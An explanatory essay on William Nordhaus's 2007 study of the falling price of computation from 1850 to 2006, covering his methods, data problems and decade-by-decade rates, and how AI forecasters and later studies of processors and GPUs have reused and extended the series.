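# Nordhaus's "Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing" as a baseline for AI forecasts

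## How Nordhaus measured the price of computing

Economists have studied the falling price of computers since the 1960s, but most of their work begins with the mainframes of the 1950s. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2007) tracks the price of computation from 1850, when clerks calculated by hand, through adding machines, punched cards and mainframes to the personal computers of 2006.

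William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his work on climate change, began the study when commentators were crediting computers with a "new economy". He wondered how new it was, since mainframes had been in use long before anyone used the phrase, and mechanical calculators long before that. He wanted to know how recent progress in computing compared with progress in the age of calculators and clerks.

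Nordhaus needed the price of something people had bought throughout the period. He couldn't simply compare the prices of machines, because an adding machine from 1905 and a computer from 2006 are very different goods. Economists usually adjust for such differences in quality with a hedonic price index, which prices a product's features, such as memory or clock speed. That method doesn't work as far back as 1850, because those features don't apply to clerks calculating by hand. Nordhaus instead priced the work done, in inflation-adjusted dollars per unit of work. This is the inverse of price-performance, which is how much computing speed or work a dollar buys after inflation.

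### Where the series came from

The idea came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who gathered figures on the speed and cost of past machines to judge when machines would have the computing power of a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, plotted 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and rated them in MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of processor speed).

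In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus named Moravec's study as his inspiration but complained that Moravec had documented little of the data and that some of it was inaccurate. He therefore worked with Eric Weese of Yale, who did most of the historical research, to check the data against original sources, but they never checked all of it. In the paper's appendix, Nordhaus marked about 90 of the 187 power ratings as taken unchanged from Moravec.

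The study's July 2001 draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), covered 107 devices, the March 2002 working paper covered 187, and the 2007 article covered 253. The unit also changed, from "MIPS-equivalents" to "units of computer power" and then, in the published article, to "computations per second". Most AI forecasters cite the working paper, whose figures are not directly comparable with the article's. Hand calculation, for example, costs $16,400 per million units in the working paper and $458 in the article, mostly because the units differ.

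### A scale on which a clerk scores one

The 2007 paper measures computer power in computations per second (CPS), and a million CPS make one MCPS. Nordhaus set the scale so that a person calculating by hand scores one CPS. As a rough guide, anyone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. (In 2002 he used a slower clerk, who took ten seconds to add and two minutes to multiply.) The name is a little misleading, because CPS is an index of speed and not a count of operations. Someone who scores one CPS still needs seven seconds for a single addition.

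No single test covers both a clerk calculating by hand and a modern computer, so Nordhaus used a series of measures, each suited to the machines of its time, and converted them all to a single scale.

The first measure in the chain is addition time. Until the Second World War, virtually all commercial machines could only add, so their speeds are easy to compare as long as the numbers being added are the same length.

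To connect adding machines with computers, he borrowed a formula from Moravec, who defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. In the 2007 version it reads:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator is the information in one operation, in bits. The 6 is a fixed allowance, apparently for the choice of instruction. Moravec assumed a repertoire of 32 instructions, and picking one takes five bits. The logarithm of memory is the number of bits needed to specify one location in memory. The last term is for the number being operated on, since a word is the group of digits a machine handles at once. The denominator is the average time of an operation, in seconds, for a workload of seven additions to every multiplication.

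The clerk works with five-digit decimal numbers, which are about 16.6 bits long, and the formula halves this to 8.3. Nordhaus gives manual calculation a memory of one decimal digit, or 3.32 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of 3.32 is 1.7. Adding these two figures to the formula's constant of 6 gives a numerator of 16 bits. The average operation takes (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds, so the clerk's score is 16 ÷ 16, or one.

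The score in this formula depends almost entirely on speed. Doubling a machine's speed doubles its score, while doubling its memory adds only one bit to a numerator that is already around 50 for a personal computer. The formula appealed to Nordhaus largely because the four inputs are available for virtually every computer back to 1940, and he could estimate them for older devices. It does not account for software or operating systems.

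The 2002 paper uses a different form of the formula, with the whole word length in the numerator and a multiplier of 0.05, and its unit is less clear. Nordhaus describes one unit there as the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers in a second. He says that a machine that performs 20 million additions a second, multiplies five times more slowly and has 640 bits of memory rates one million units, but the printed formula gives about 31 million. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, put a copy of the appendix online as the *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, with a warning that the data look orders of magnitude different from other sources. The confusion over the unit may be part of the reason.

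For computers from the war until about 1975, Nordhaus also used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight (1966), in *Changes in Computer Performance*, rated 225 computers by the number of standard operations they could perform per second, once for scientific and once for commercial work. His advantage over Moravec was that he looked at what computers actually did. He measured the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, such as accounting and inventory control, where Moravec had assumed seven additions to one multiplication. Nordhaus summarises the result in the 2002 paper as:

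computer power ≈ 10⁶ × √{[(word length − 7) × memory] ÷ [calculation time + input-output time]}

This account of Knight's formula can only be a sketch. As printed, the formula would give a machine twice as fast at everything a score only 1.4 times as high, so the square root presumably applies to word length and memory alone. The formula adds input-output time, the time a machine spends reading data in and writing results out, which could slow an early computer badly. Knight's ratings survive in two magazine articles, which contain 310 rows of them according to the blog post *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023). Nordhaus could find no trace of the measurements behind the weights. For many machines of this period, the 2002 appendix uses the geometric mean of a Moravec score and a Knight score.

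The next link is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A computer has an internal clock that paces its work, and its MIPS rating is the clock rate divided by the number of clock cycles per instruction, then by a million. A machine that executes ten million instructions in two seconds rates 5 MIPS. Nordhaus was scathing about this measure in 2002 and compared it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. The measure doesn't reflect word length or whether an instruction is easy, like addition, or hard, like division. More careful studies weighted instructions according to the records of real computer centres. Later "MIPS" ratings were based on a short program called Dhrystone, written in 1984, rather than on instruction counts. Testers ran the program and divided the machine's score by that of the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer that by convention rates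 exactly 1 MIPS. On the CPS scale, the VAX is about 150 million times as powerful as a clerk.

For recent machines, Nordhaus relied on benchmark suites, which are sets of programs that a tester runs and times. The main one comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). Its 2000 edition had 12 programs that work mostly with whole numbers, including a chess game and a word processor, and 14 that work with floating-point numbers, which can have fractional parts. The second group included weather modelling, face recognition and a crash simulation.

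Supercomputers and AI chips are usually rated in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), so comparing them with Nordhaus's series requires a conversion factor. Nordhaus used roughly 475 CPS per FLOP/s. At that rate, IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer in November 2006 at 280,600 billion FLOP/s, had a speed of about 133 billion MCPS.

### The index he could not build

Nordhaus acknowledged that the chain was a substitute for his ideal index. That index would start from a list of everything people use computers for, from addition to flight simulation and DNA sequencing, with a price for each task in each year. A standard method, the Törnqvist index, would then weight the change in the logarithm of each price by that task's share of spending, averaged over the two years being compared, and link the years together. Tasks that nobody could yet perform would enter at the price at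 which demand would have dropped to zero.

Almost none of the information needed to weight different computing tasks exists. Nobody recorded how much of the world's computing in 1920 or 1970 went to payrolls and how much to ballistics, or what each was worth to its users. Modern benchmarks do not provide these weights either. Most count every task equally, and the SPEC suite includes quantum chromodynamics, the physics of the forces between quarks, which Nordhaus notes is probably not something families use their computers for.

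Nordhaus concluded that the index, if anything, understates the fall in the price of computing. Pricing addition alone would hardly change the trend, because CPS and addition speed rose at nearly the same rate. The fall would be steeper if the index had priced the tasks of 2006, since those could not be done at any price in 1900. Nordhaus had been less sure in 2002, when early comparisons suggested that ordinary office and home programs had sped up much less over the previous decade than the scientific programs in SPEC.

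### Clerks, abacuses and adding machines

For computers built after 1945, Nordhaus drew on US Army technical manuals up to 1961, Knight's studies, and a compilation by John McCallum that ran to 2003. He rated later machines himself. The paper's original contribution is its older data. He and Weese found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for 12 of them.

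All of the evidence is thin. Nordhaus's estimate of a clerk's speed comes partly from a 1909 book by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company. According to the book, a clerk earning eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Burroughs sold the machines, so it had an interest in a favorable comparison. Nordhaus also used Moravec's estimates and timed some hand calculations himself.

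Nordhaus based his estimate for the abacus on a 1946 match in Tokyo between the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan and an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. Adding 50 numbers of three to six digits took the abacus champion 75 seconds on average and the calculator operator 120. The two were level at multiplication and division, and the abacus won four of the five contests. Nordhaus estimated from these results that an abacus used by a champion had about four and a half times the power of hand calculation. But few users were champions, and Japanese licensing examinations from the 1950s suggested that someone at the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster than a clerk with a pencil. His charts use the novice's performance.

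Nordhaus also applied a formula meant for computers to earlier machines. Many could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. Where it was unclear what "memory" meant for a machine made of turning wheels, he counted it as one word. He even scored Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator of 1890, which could only count census cards.

The prices are no more reliable. According to the notes to the 2002 appendix, the price used for the Z1, a mechanical computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished in 1938, is the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. The price of Zuse's Z3 leaves out labour because he built it himself. The evidence only narrowed the cost of EDSAC, the Cambridge computer of 1949, to between £2,500 and $1 million, so Nordhaus and Weese kept Moravec's figure of $100,000. Estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor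 of three, and Nordhaus considered all the figures from before 1945 subject to large errors.

### What a million computations cost

Because a computer lasts for years, Nordhaus had to convert its purchase price into a cost per calculation. He did this through the user cost of capital, which is the cost of using a machine for a given period, including interest and depreciation. In the 2007 article, he charged 10 percent of the machine's price a year for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, about the hours of a full-time job. He then added operating costs. Knight had used similar reasoning in 1966, when he measured cost by the seconds of operation that a dollar of equipment would buy.

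ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, makes a convenient example, in the units and 1996 dollars of the 2002 appendix. It cost $3.3 million. A fifth of that is $660,000 a year, and 2,000 hours are 7.2 million seconds, so each second of use cost about 9 cents. ENIAC rated 1,470 units of computer power and needed 680 seconds for a million units of work, which comes to $62. Operating costs bring the total in the appendix to $65. (The text of the 2002 paper gives depreciation as 20 percent, which would make the annual charge 30 percent, but the appendix figures for ENIAC and other machines fit a charge of 20 percent in all.)

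Operating costs were a much larger share of the cost of computing on cheaper devices than on ENIAC. A million units of work on a 1905 Burroughs adding machine cost $3,620, of which the machine itself accounted for only $634. Most of the rest must have been the operator's wages. Nearly a century later, capital made up little more than a third of the cost of computing on a $1,100 Dell.

Hand calculation is the simplest case because there is no machine to pay for. At one computation per second, a million computations take 278 hours. Nordhaus prices them at $458 in 2006 dollars, or about $1.65 an hour, which is in effect a nineteenth-century clerk's pay.

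Nordhaus's charts and tables give a price "per MCPS", which is the cost of a million computations, or of using a machine with a speed of one MCPS for one second. It is not the purchase price of such a machine. Moravec's chart, *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3* (1998), does use purchase prices, and gives the number of MIPS in $1,000 of computer. On the assumptions of the 2007 article, a machine's purchase price per MCPS is 36 million times its capital cost per million computations.

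Nordhaus thought that errors of 10 or 20 percent in the cost of particular machines would hardly matter, given how fast performance improved. That seems right for the long trend, but such errors matter more to anyone who wants the exact price of computing in a given year.

### Does the chain drift?

Nordhaus built his index by chaining several measures together, so small errors at each link could accumulate. To check for this, he compared the index with a direct test of arithmetic speed. His Yale colleague Ray Fair ran a short program on a Dell with a 1.7 GHz processor, which performed 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus reports that, by Moravec's formula, these speeds make the Dell 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a clerk. The chained index, which links the two through Knight's measure, MIPS and the benchmark suites, gave 4.1 × 10¹¹.

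The agreement is probably not so close. Putting the printed timings through the 2007 formula gives a figure nearer 1.5 × 10¹¹, and the 2002 appendix lists a Dell with the same clock speed at only 75 billion times manual. The level of the index is therefore uncertain by a factor of several. An error of a factor of three, spread over the six decades after the war, would change annual growth by less than two percentage points, which is small compared with the rates Nordhaus found. The test does show that the joins have not thrown the index off by orders of magnitude. But it compares the Dell and the clerk only on arithmetic, so it cannot show that arithmetic speed is a good measure of a modern computer.

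Comparisons among the modern benchmarks gave more mixed results. Two popular suites ranked 30 personal computers, tested between December 1998 and November 1999, in much the same order, but one showed performance per dollar improving by 38 percent a year and the other by 24 percent. Nordhaus and Weese asked the publishers why but got no explanation.

Nordhaus's measure covers computational capacity. He lists many omissions, including connectivity, reliability, size, portability, the cost of software and what software adds. Software mattered little when the main accessory was a roll of paper, but it matters a great deal now. The measure also counts the whole price of a personal computer as the price of computation, including parts that don't compute. In late 2005, an Intel Pentium 4 processor sold for $218, and the Dell computer built around it sold for $809.

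## What the series shows from 1850 to 2006

Nordhaus estimates that computers in 2006 were about 2 trillion times as fast as a clerk calculating by hand in 1850. A dollar, after inflation, bought about 7 trillion times as much computing, and an hour's wages bought about 73 trillion times as much. The wage figure is higher because pay rose roughly tenfold relative to prices.

The article's totals for the growth in computing performance vary. The abstract gives a range of 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold. For performance in constant dollars, the conclusion gives 2 trillion and the results section gives 7 trillion. The figure of 7 trillion fits the prices, which fall from $458 for a million computations by hand to about $6 × 10⁻¹¹ in 2006. The discrepancy hardly affects the trend, since a factor of three or four spread over a century and a half changes yearly growth by less than one percentage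 point. Nordhaus's 2002 working paper reported only a 600 billion-fold gain in performance per dollar, but its series stops four years earlier. Four more years at the pace of the late 1990s would bring the gain to about 7 trillion.

Over the whole period, the three measures grew by an average of 18 to 21 percent a year. Almost all of the gain came after the Second World War, so few decades had growth close to that average.

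### The break around 1944

Mechanical calculators were faster and cheaper than clerks, but they improved slowly. Before the Second World War, the best machines were between ten and 100 times as fast as hand calculation. On the typical machine of 1900 to 1939, a million computations cost $92, a fifth of the cost by hand. Nordhaus put the rate of improvement at around 3 percent a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. The number of machines in use grew faster. He estimates that manufacturers had built about 330 calculating machines by 1870 and 910,000 by 1920.

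The price then began to fall rapidly. Nordhaus ran a Chow test, which checks whether two separate trends fit the data better than one, and found that the break most likely came in 1944. Neighbouring years fit nearly as well, so the date is approximate, and his earlier working paper placed the break at 1940. Both dates fall in the period when engineers were moving from mechanical calculators to relays and vacuum tubes and developing the stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory. Relative to wages, the price of computing fell by 47 percent a year over the six decades after the war, compared with 6 percent a year for electricity in the half-century after its introduction.

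Some researchers question whether the record shows a sudden break. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted several kinds of curve to six long records of progress in storing, sending and processing information. They rejected steady exponential growth in all six, but could not choose between two exponential trends with a break and a smooth, continually steepening curve. They declined to treat their break points as technological revolutions, and asked what would rule out a third trend if the data allow two.

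They used a different dataset, which included only record-setting machines. In Nordhaus's own data, productivity growth does not speed up steadily in the post-war decades, which is evidence against a smooth curve. But his pre-war data are so sparse that the sharpness of the turn is much less certain than the difference between the two eras.

### Rates by decade

To see how the pace changed after the war, Nordhaus fitted a spline regression, a line made of straight segments joined end to end, to the prices of 235 machines. He let the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that, so each slope shows how fast prices fell in that decade.

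He states all of these as logarithmic growth rates, meaning the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. For small changes a logarithmic rate is almost the same as an ordinary percentage, but for changes as fast as those in computing the two differ widely. Logarithmic rates also give the same number for a fall in price and the matching rise in price-performance. If the price halves every year, it falls by 50 percent in ordinary terms and price-performance rises by 100 percent, but both change by 69 percent in logarithmic terms. Dividing 69 by the logarithmic percentage rate gives the doubling time in years.

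| Period | Yearly fall in price (logarithmic) | Doubling time of price-performance | Gain per dollar over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 percent | about 115 years | 1.06 times |
| 1945–1955 | 45 percent | 1.5 years | 90 times |
| 1955–1965 | 43 percent | 1.6 years | 70 times |
| 1965–1975 | 36 percent | 1.9 years | 38 times |
| 1975–1985 | 22 percent | 3.2 years | 9 times |
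| 1985–1995 | 74 percent | 0.9 years | 1,700 times |
| 1995–2006 | 61 percent | 1.1 years | 440 times |

The pace of improvement varied too much for a single rate to describe the series. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows ninefold in a decade at the 1975–85 pace and about 1,700-fold at the 1985–95 pace. Nordhaus gives an average improvement of 45 percent a year since 1945, which fits the first two post-war decades but none of the later ones.

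Some of the variation may be noise. The changes of slope in 1945 and 1985 are highly significant, but those in 1955, 1965 and 1995 are small enough to be due to chance, and the one in 1975 is borderline. The pre-war rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The conclusion that prices fell fast after the war and faster from the mid-1980s is safer than one that depends on the difference between 74 and 61 percent.

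The choice of breakpoints also affects which periods look fast or slow. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus put the spline's breakpoints at 1940, 1950 and so on, and found the slow period in 1960–80 and the fastest progress after 1990. That version uses ordinary growth rates, while the 2007 table uses logarithmic ones, so the 2002 figure of 80 percent a year for 1990–2001 looks much higher than anything in the table. The equivalent logarithmic rate is 59 percent.

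Even the 2007 article mixes logarithmic and ordinary growth rates once. Nordhaus reports that the speed of the world's top supercomputer grew by 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, which he says is higher than the rate for smaller machines. The speeds he quotes imply a logarithmic rate of 63 percent, so 87 must be the ordinary rate. Supercomputers were poor value for raw speed. An IBM model listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell personal computer.

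Nordhaus could not work out when the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s began or what caused it. His medians for each decade offer a partial clue. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median machine's speed only doubled and its memory fell by half, which suggests that small personal computers were displacing mainframes in the sample. That could explain the stall in speed, but it explains the slower fall in price less well, since the small machines were also cheap.

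The 1950s price in that table of medians, $76.40 for a million computations, should almost certainly be $0.764. The printed figure is three times the one for the 1940s, but Nordhaus's growth rates show the price falling by 39 percent a year between the two decades, and the labour cost in the same table falls 45-fold. The labour cost for the 1980s also appears to be wrong, by a factor of ten.

### Moore's law

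People often credit the falling price of computing to Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip had been doubling every year. Nordhaus writes that Moore later expected a doubling every 18 months, or 46 percent a year in logarithmic terms. According to Nagy and colleagues, Moore revised the doubling time to two years in 1975, or 35 percent a year in the same terms.

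The price of computation had already been falling for two decades when Moore made the observation now known as Moore's law. Computers in those decades were built from vacuum tubes and then from separate transistors. Nordhaus finds that the cost of a computation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64 percent a year after that.

Computer power has grown faster than both transistor density and clock speed, so neither alone determines how fast a computer works. By Nordhaus's calculation, computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would imply. From 1938 to 2006, it grew about 10 points a year faster than clock speed, so computers were also doing more per clock cycle.

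### Official price indexes

Government statisticians need a price index for computers to convert spending on them into real output. If the index falls too slowly, the statistics understate how much computing the economy produces and how productive computer makers are.

Nordhaus's index fell much faster than the official and academic price indexes. Between 1990 and 2004, the official US index for computers and peripherals fell by 18 percent a year after inflation, and two official indexes for personal computers and workstations fell by 29 and 31 percent over roughly the same years. Academic studies of personal computers put the fall at 37 or 38 percent. Nordhaus's index fell by 51 percent a year from 1969 to 2005 and by 58 percent from 1990 to 2002.

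Nordhaus offers two explanations. The first is that the official indexes measure the price of a computer's inputs, while his measures the price of its performance. A hedonic index depends on its list of features, and the list the government used for desktop computers from 1999 to 2003 included clock speed, memory, disk size and extras such as speakers and a DVD drive, but no test of how quickly the machine did anything. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which uses Nordhaus's own data, summarises his objection that the method adjusts linearly for a fixed set of input features, while the features that matter keep changing.

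In the working paper, Nordhaus gave an example of how unstable the results can be. The economists Ernst Berndt, Zvi Griliches and Neal Rappaport had estimated the value of each feature of personal computers year by year. The estimated value of extra memory switched between positive and negative, and the estimate for speed varied more than tenfold. Depending on the statistical specification, the estimated fall in desktop prices from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 10 to 37 percent a year. The government has since partly met the objection. *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' model for desktop microprocessors now includes a performance benchmark.

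The other explanation, which Nordhaus considers more important, is that computers now do much more than compute. Most of the price of his 2005 Dell went on things other than the processor, and those things get cheaper more slowly. If computation makes up a quarter of what a buyer pays for and falls in price by 50 percent a year, while the rest falls by 10 percent, an index for the whole machine falls by only about 20 percent. Nordhaus's own prices also include these other things, and he estimates that leaving them out would raise the yearly fall from 45 to 48 percent over the four decades to 2005.

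The government's price index for semiconductors supports this second explanation. It fell by 50.5 percent a year from 1990 to 2004, close to Nordhaus's rate for computation. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, also found that their own hedonic index of microprocessor prices stayed close to the official one until 2004. Statisticians who priced the chips that do the computing got a result near Nordhaus's, even with a method he distrusted, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a "computer".

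### Rival benchmarks

To test whether ordinary programs sped up as much as his index implies, Nordhaus spliced together several editions of WorldBench, a magazine's suite of tests built on common personal-computer software, to cover 1992 to 2002. Performance per constant dollar rose by 52 percent a year on WorldBench and by 62 percent on his own measure. The two samples contained different computers, which may explain part of the gap.

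A gap of ten points a year compounds to a factor of 2.7 over a decade. A smaller comparison, of seven machines tested over two years in the mid-1990s, showed no sign of a gap. Performance improved by 66 percent a year on WorldBench and 67 percent on the more scientific SPEC suite, but seven machines are too few to settle whether one exists. Both sets of tests indicate very rapid progress, with performance doubling in a little over a year, but neither can determine the rate to within a few points.

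### Cheaper computing and economic welfare

Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 the American economy had about a thousandth of a clerk's worth of machine computing for every hour that people worked. By the middle of the century it had about one clerk's worth, and by 2005 about a trillion clerks' worth. He warns against inferring a comparable gain in welfare from these figures. As computation got cheaper, people used it for less and less valuable purposes, so the value of an extra computation probably fell about as fast as its cost.

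The gain also depends on computers' share of the economy's capital, because progress in one kind of capital adds to welfare roughly in proportion to its share of the total. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same rate of progress would have contributed about a twentieth as much in 1945 as in 2000. In 1900 the share of calculating machines was roughly a twentieth of its 1945 level. Computing prices were falling steeply by the 1950s, but by this reasoning the decline mattered little to the economy as a whole until late in the century.

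A decade later, Nordhaus (2017) argued more generally in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that fast progress in computing has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth", because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how readily buyers and producers can substitute information for everything else. In American data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, he found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a shrinking share of spending.

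## How the series has been reused and extended since 2006

Nordhaus's data stop in 2006. AI forecasters have mostly used one number from them, the average rate at which computing got cheaper after about 1940, and compared it with estimates from other sources. Other researchers have extended the series, but with different chips and different measures of speed, so their rates are hard to compare with his.

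### Four estimates with shared sources

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared Nordhaus's 2001 draft with three other long-run estimates. It concluded that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s.

In a 2008 report on what it would take to simulate a human brain, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar. Data used by Muehlhauser and Rieber in 2014 showed a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, or tenfold every 5.2 years. The last estimate came from a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware that could reach a billion FLOP/s, which implies a tenfold gain every four years. AI Impacts called this table dubious. It had only two entries from before 1990, and its price for 2015 was less than a tenth of the prices AI Impacts found elsewhere.

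Excluding Wikipedia's, the three remaining estimates for MIPS or a similar measure are between 5 and 5.6 years. They share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. According to AI Impacts, two of them rely on Moravec's data. Nordhaus took much of his data from Moravec, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a dataset by Koh and Magee that also came largely from him. Sandberg and Bostrom used John McCallum's list of processors, which seems to be separate from Moravec's work, but Nordhaus used the same list for his most recent machines. Their result is therefore a better check on Nordhaus's for the decades before 1980, for which he relied mostly on other sources. AI Impacts suggested checking Moravec's figures because so many people had reused them.

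AI Impacts quotes a growth rate of 55 percent a year since 1940 from the 2001 draft, while the 2007 article gives 45 percent a year since 1945. The two rates are close, because 55 percent is an ordinary growth rate and 45 percent is a logarithmic one, equivalent to 57 percent in ordinary terms (e^0.45 = 1.57). At either rate, price-performance doubles in a little over a year and a half. Growth is slowest in the March 2002 version, where Nordhaus gives 48 percent in one place and 49 in another.

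### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

AI Impacts also noticed that the values on the vertical axis of Nordhaus's main chart differed from other sources, including Moravec, by about seven orders of magnitude, and suspected a labelling error. It had still not had time to investigate when it put the appendix data online in 2018.

The figures in the 2002 paper are enough to explain the gap. The chart shows the cost of using a computer, while the other sources show the cost of buying one. Nordhaus's table of typical machines lists one for 2000 that costs $2,110 and has a speed of 1,560 million units. The column heading calls the $2,110 a cost per unit of computer power, but the appendix makes clear that it is the price of a whole machine. Dividing the price by the speed gives $1.35 per million units of speed.

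Spreading each year's charge over 7.2 million seconds, as for ENIAC, converts this purchase price into a cost of use. At the 30 percent a year given in the paper's text, the cost is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ dollars per second. At the 20 percent that fits the appendix, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ dollars per second before adding operating costs. The table lists 6.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the purchase price is about 20 million times the printed figure, or 7.3 orders of magnitude larger.

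Nordhaus's figure of $1.35 is close to the others if it is read as a purchase price. He calibrated his unit so that a million equal one MIPS, and in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data a MIPS cost about $5 in 2000. That is less than four times his figure, a modest difference given how much the sources differ on individual machines.

The chart's label is easy to misread because it describes the axis as the cost "per million standardized operations per second", which sounds like the price of a machine with that speed. A reader who took it that way would value the $2,110 computer at about a hundredth of a cent. The mistake changes the level of the series but hardly affects its growth rate, so it doesn't undermine AI Impacts' comparison of growth rates.

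### Slower gains in ordinary processors

Until about 2004, chipmakers could fit more transistors into a given area without using more power, a trend called Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat kept clock speeds from rising much further, and manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help with work that can be split into parallel parts but do little for a task that has to run in sequence.

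Coyle and Hampton, two Cambridge economists who had Nordhaus's workbook, measured how prices changed over this period. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain many countries' weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s. They chained together three editions of the SPEC benchmarks, matched the scores to chip prices (some from archived web pages), and fitted a line whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015.

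Their rates look far lower than Nordhaus's because they are base-10 logarithms, although the paper prints them as percentages. Multiplying them by 2.3 converts them to natural logarithms, which Nordhaus uses. They report that the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 19.5 percent a year in 2000–2005. That is 45 percent in natural logarithms, so price-performance doubled every 1.5 years. The doubling time rose to 3.4 years in 2005–2015 and to more than 20 years in 2015–2022.

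The 20-year doubling time depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks it averages. On that benchmark, which times a single floating-point job, the cost of computing rose by about 15 percent a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work may have raised the price of chips that do well on this test, and that pandemic shortages may have made things worse. Without that benchmark, the average doubling time is 7.7 years. It is 5.9 years on the benchmark that measures how many integer jobs a machine finishes in a given time, which gives full credit for extra cores. Progress slowed a great deal on all of these measures, but the 20-year figure is misleading on its own.

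The date of the slowdown is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet by the paper's own estimates the yearly fall in cost halved after 2005, a statistically significant change on three of the four benchmarks. The later date fits multi-core machines, whose speed kept improving at about the old pace until 2015. The new series covers only processors, while Nordhaus priced whole computers, so the two series cannot simply be joined.

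### Graphics chips

From around 2010, AI researchers increasingly used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw video images. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once.

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It left out earlier models because they were hard to use for anything except graphics and their speed figures were doubtful. It found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Its table of earlier work lists a doubling time of 1.6 years for Nordhaus. Over a decade, the GPU rate yields about 17 times as much computing per dollar, and the Nordhaus rate about 76 times.

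Even this comparison understates the change in pace, because the 1.6-year doubling time is an average since 1940. Nordhaus found growth of 80 percent a year in the 1990s, which means doubling every 1.2 years.

The doubling time for GPUs depends on which ones are counted. For 26 models common in machine-learning research, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years, but it suspected that laboratories had simply bought better chips as their budgets grew. For the model offering the best value in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and one of the faster ones, 1.8 years, used only nine data points. Epoch also lists 2.3 years twice, under AI Impacts and under Sandberg and Bostrom, but these are the same estimate because AI Impacts adopted Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for FLOP/s.

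Coyle and Hampton reanalyzed Epoch's GPU data, allowing the trend to change in 2015. They found a doubling time of 2.1 years before that date and 3.7 years after it. The average of about 2.5 years therefore doesn't show that growth slowed.

They then tried to combine the two kinds of chip in one index, but nobody knows how much of the world's computing runs on each, the same problem that had stopped Nordhaus from building his ideal index. The price-performance of all chips would have doubled every 16 years after 2015 if GPUs' share had grown to 5 percent by the end of the period, and every 3.6 years if it had grown to 50 percent. Using weights from a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers gives a doubling time of about five years.

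### Peak speed and shorter numbers

Nordhaus's figures for recent computers came mostly from programs that a tester ran to completion. Studies of AI chips nearly always use peak speed, the manufacturer's stated maximum number of operations per second. Both kinds of figure can be given in FLOP/s, which can hide the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom took their FLOP/s figures from LINPACK, a program that solves large systems of equations, while Epoch's are theoretical maximums. Sandberg and Bostrom also found that FLOP/s had grown more slowly than MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89. A fixed conversion factor between FLOP/s and an older unit, such as the one Nordhaus used for supercomputers, will therefore become less accurate over a long period.

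Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but 16 or fewer can be enough for AI. Calculations with shorter numbers are faster and take up less of the chip.

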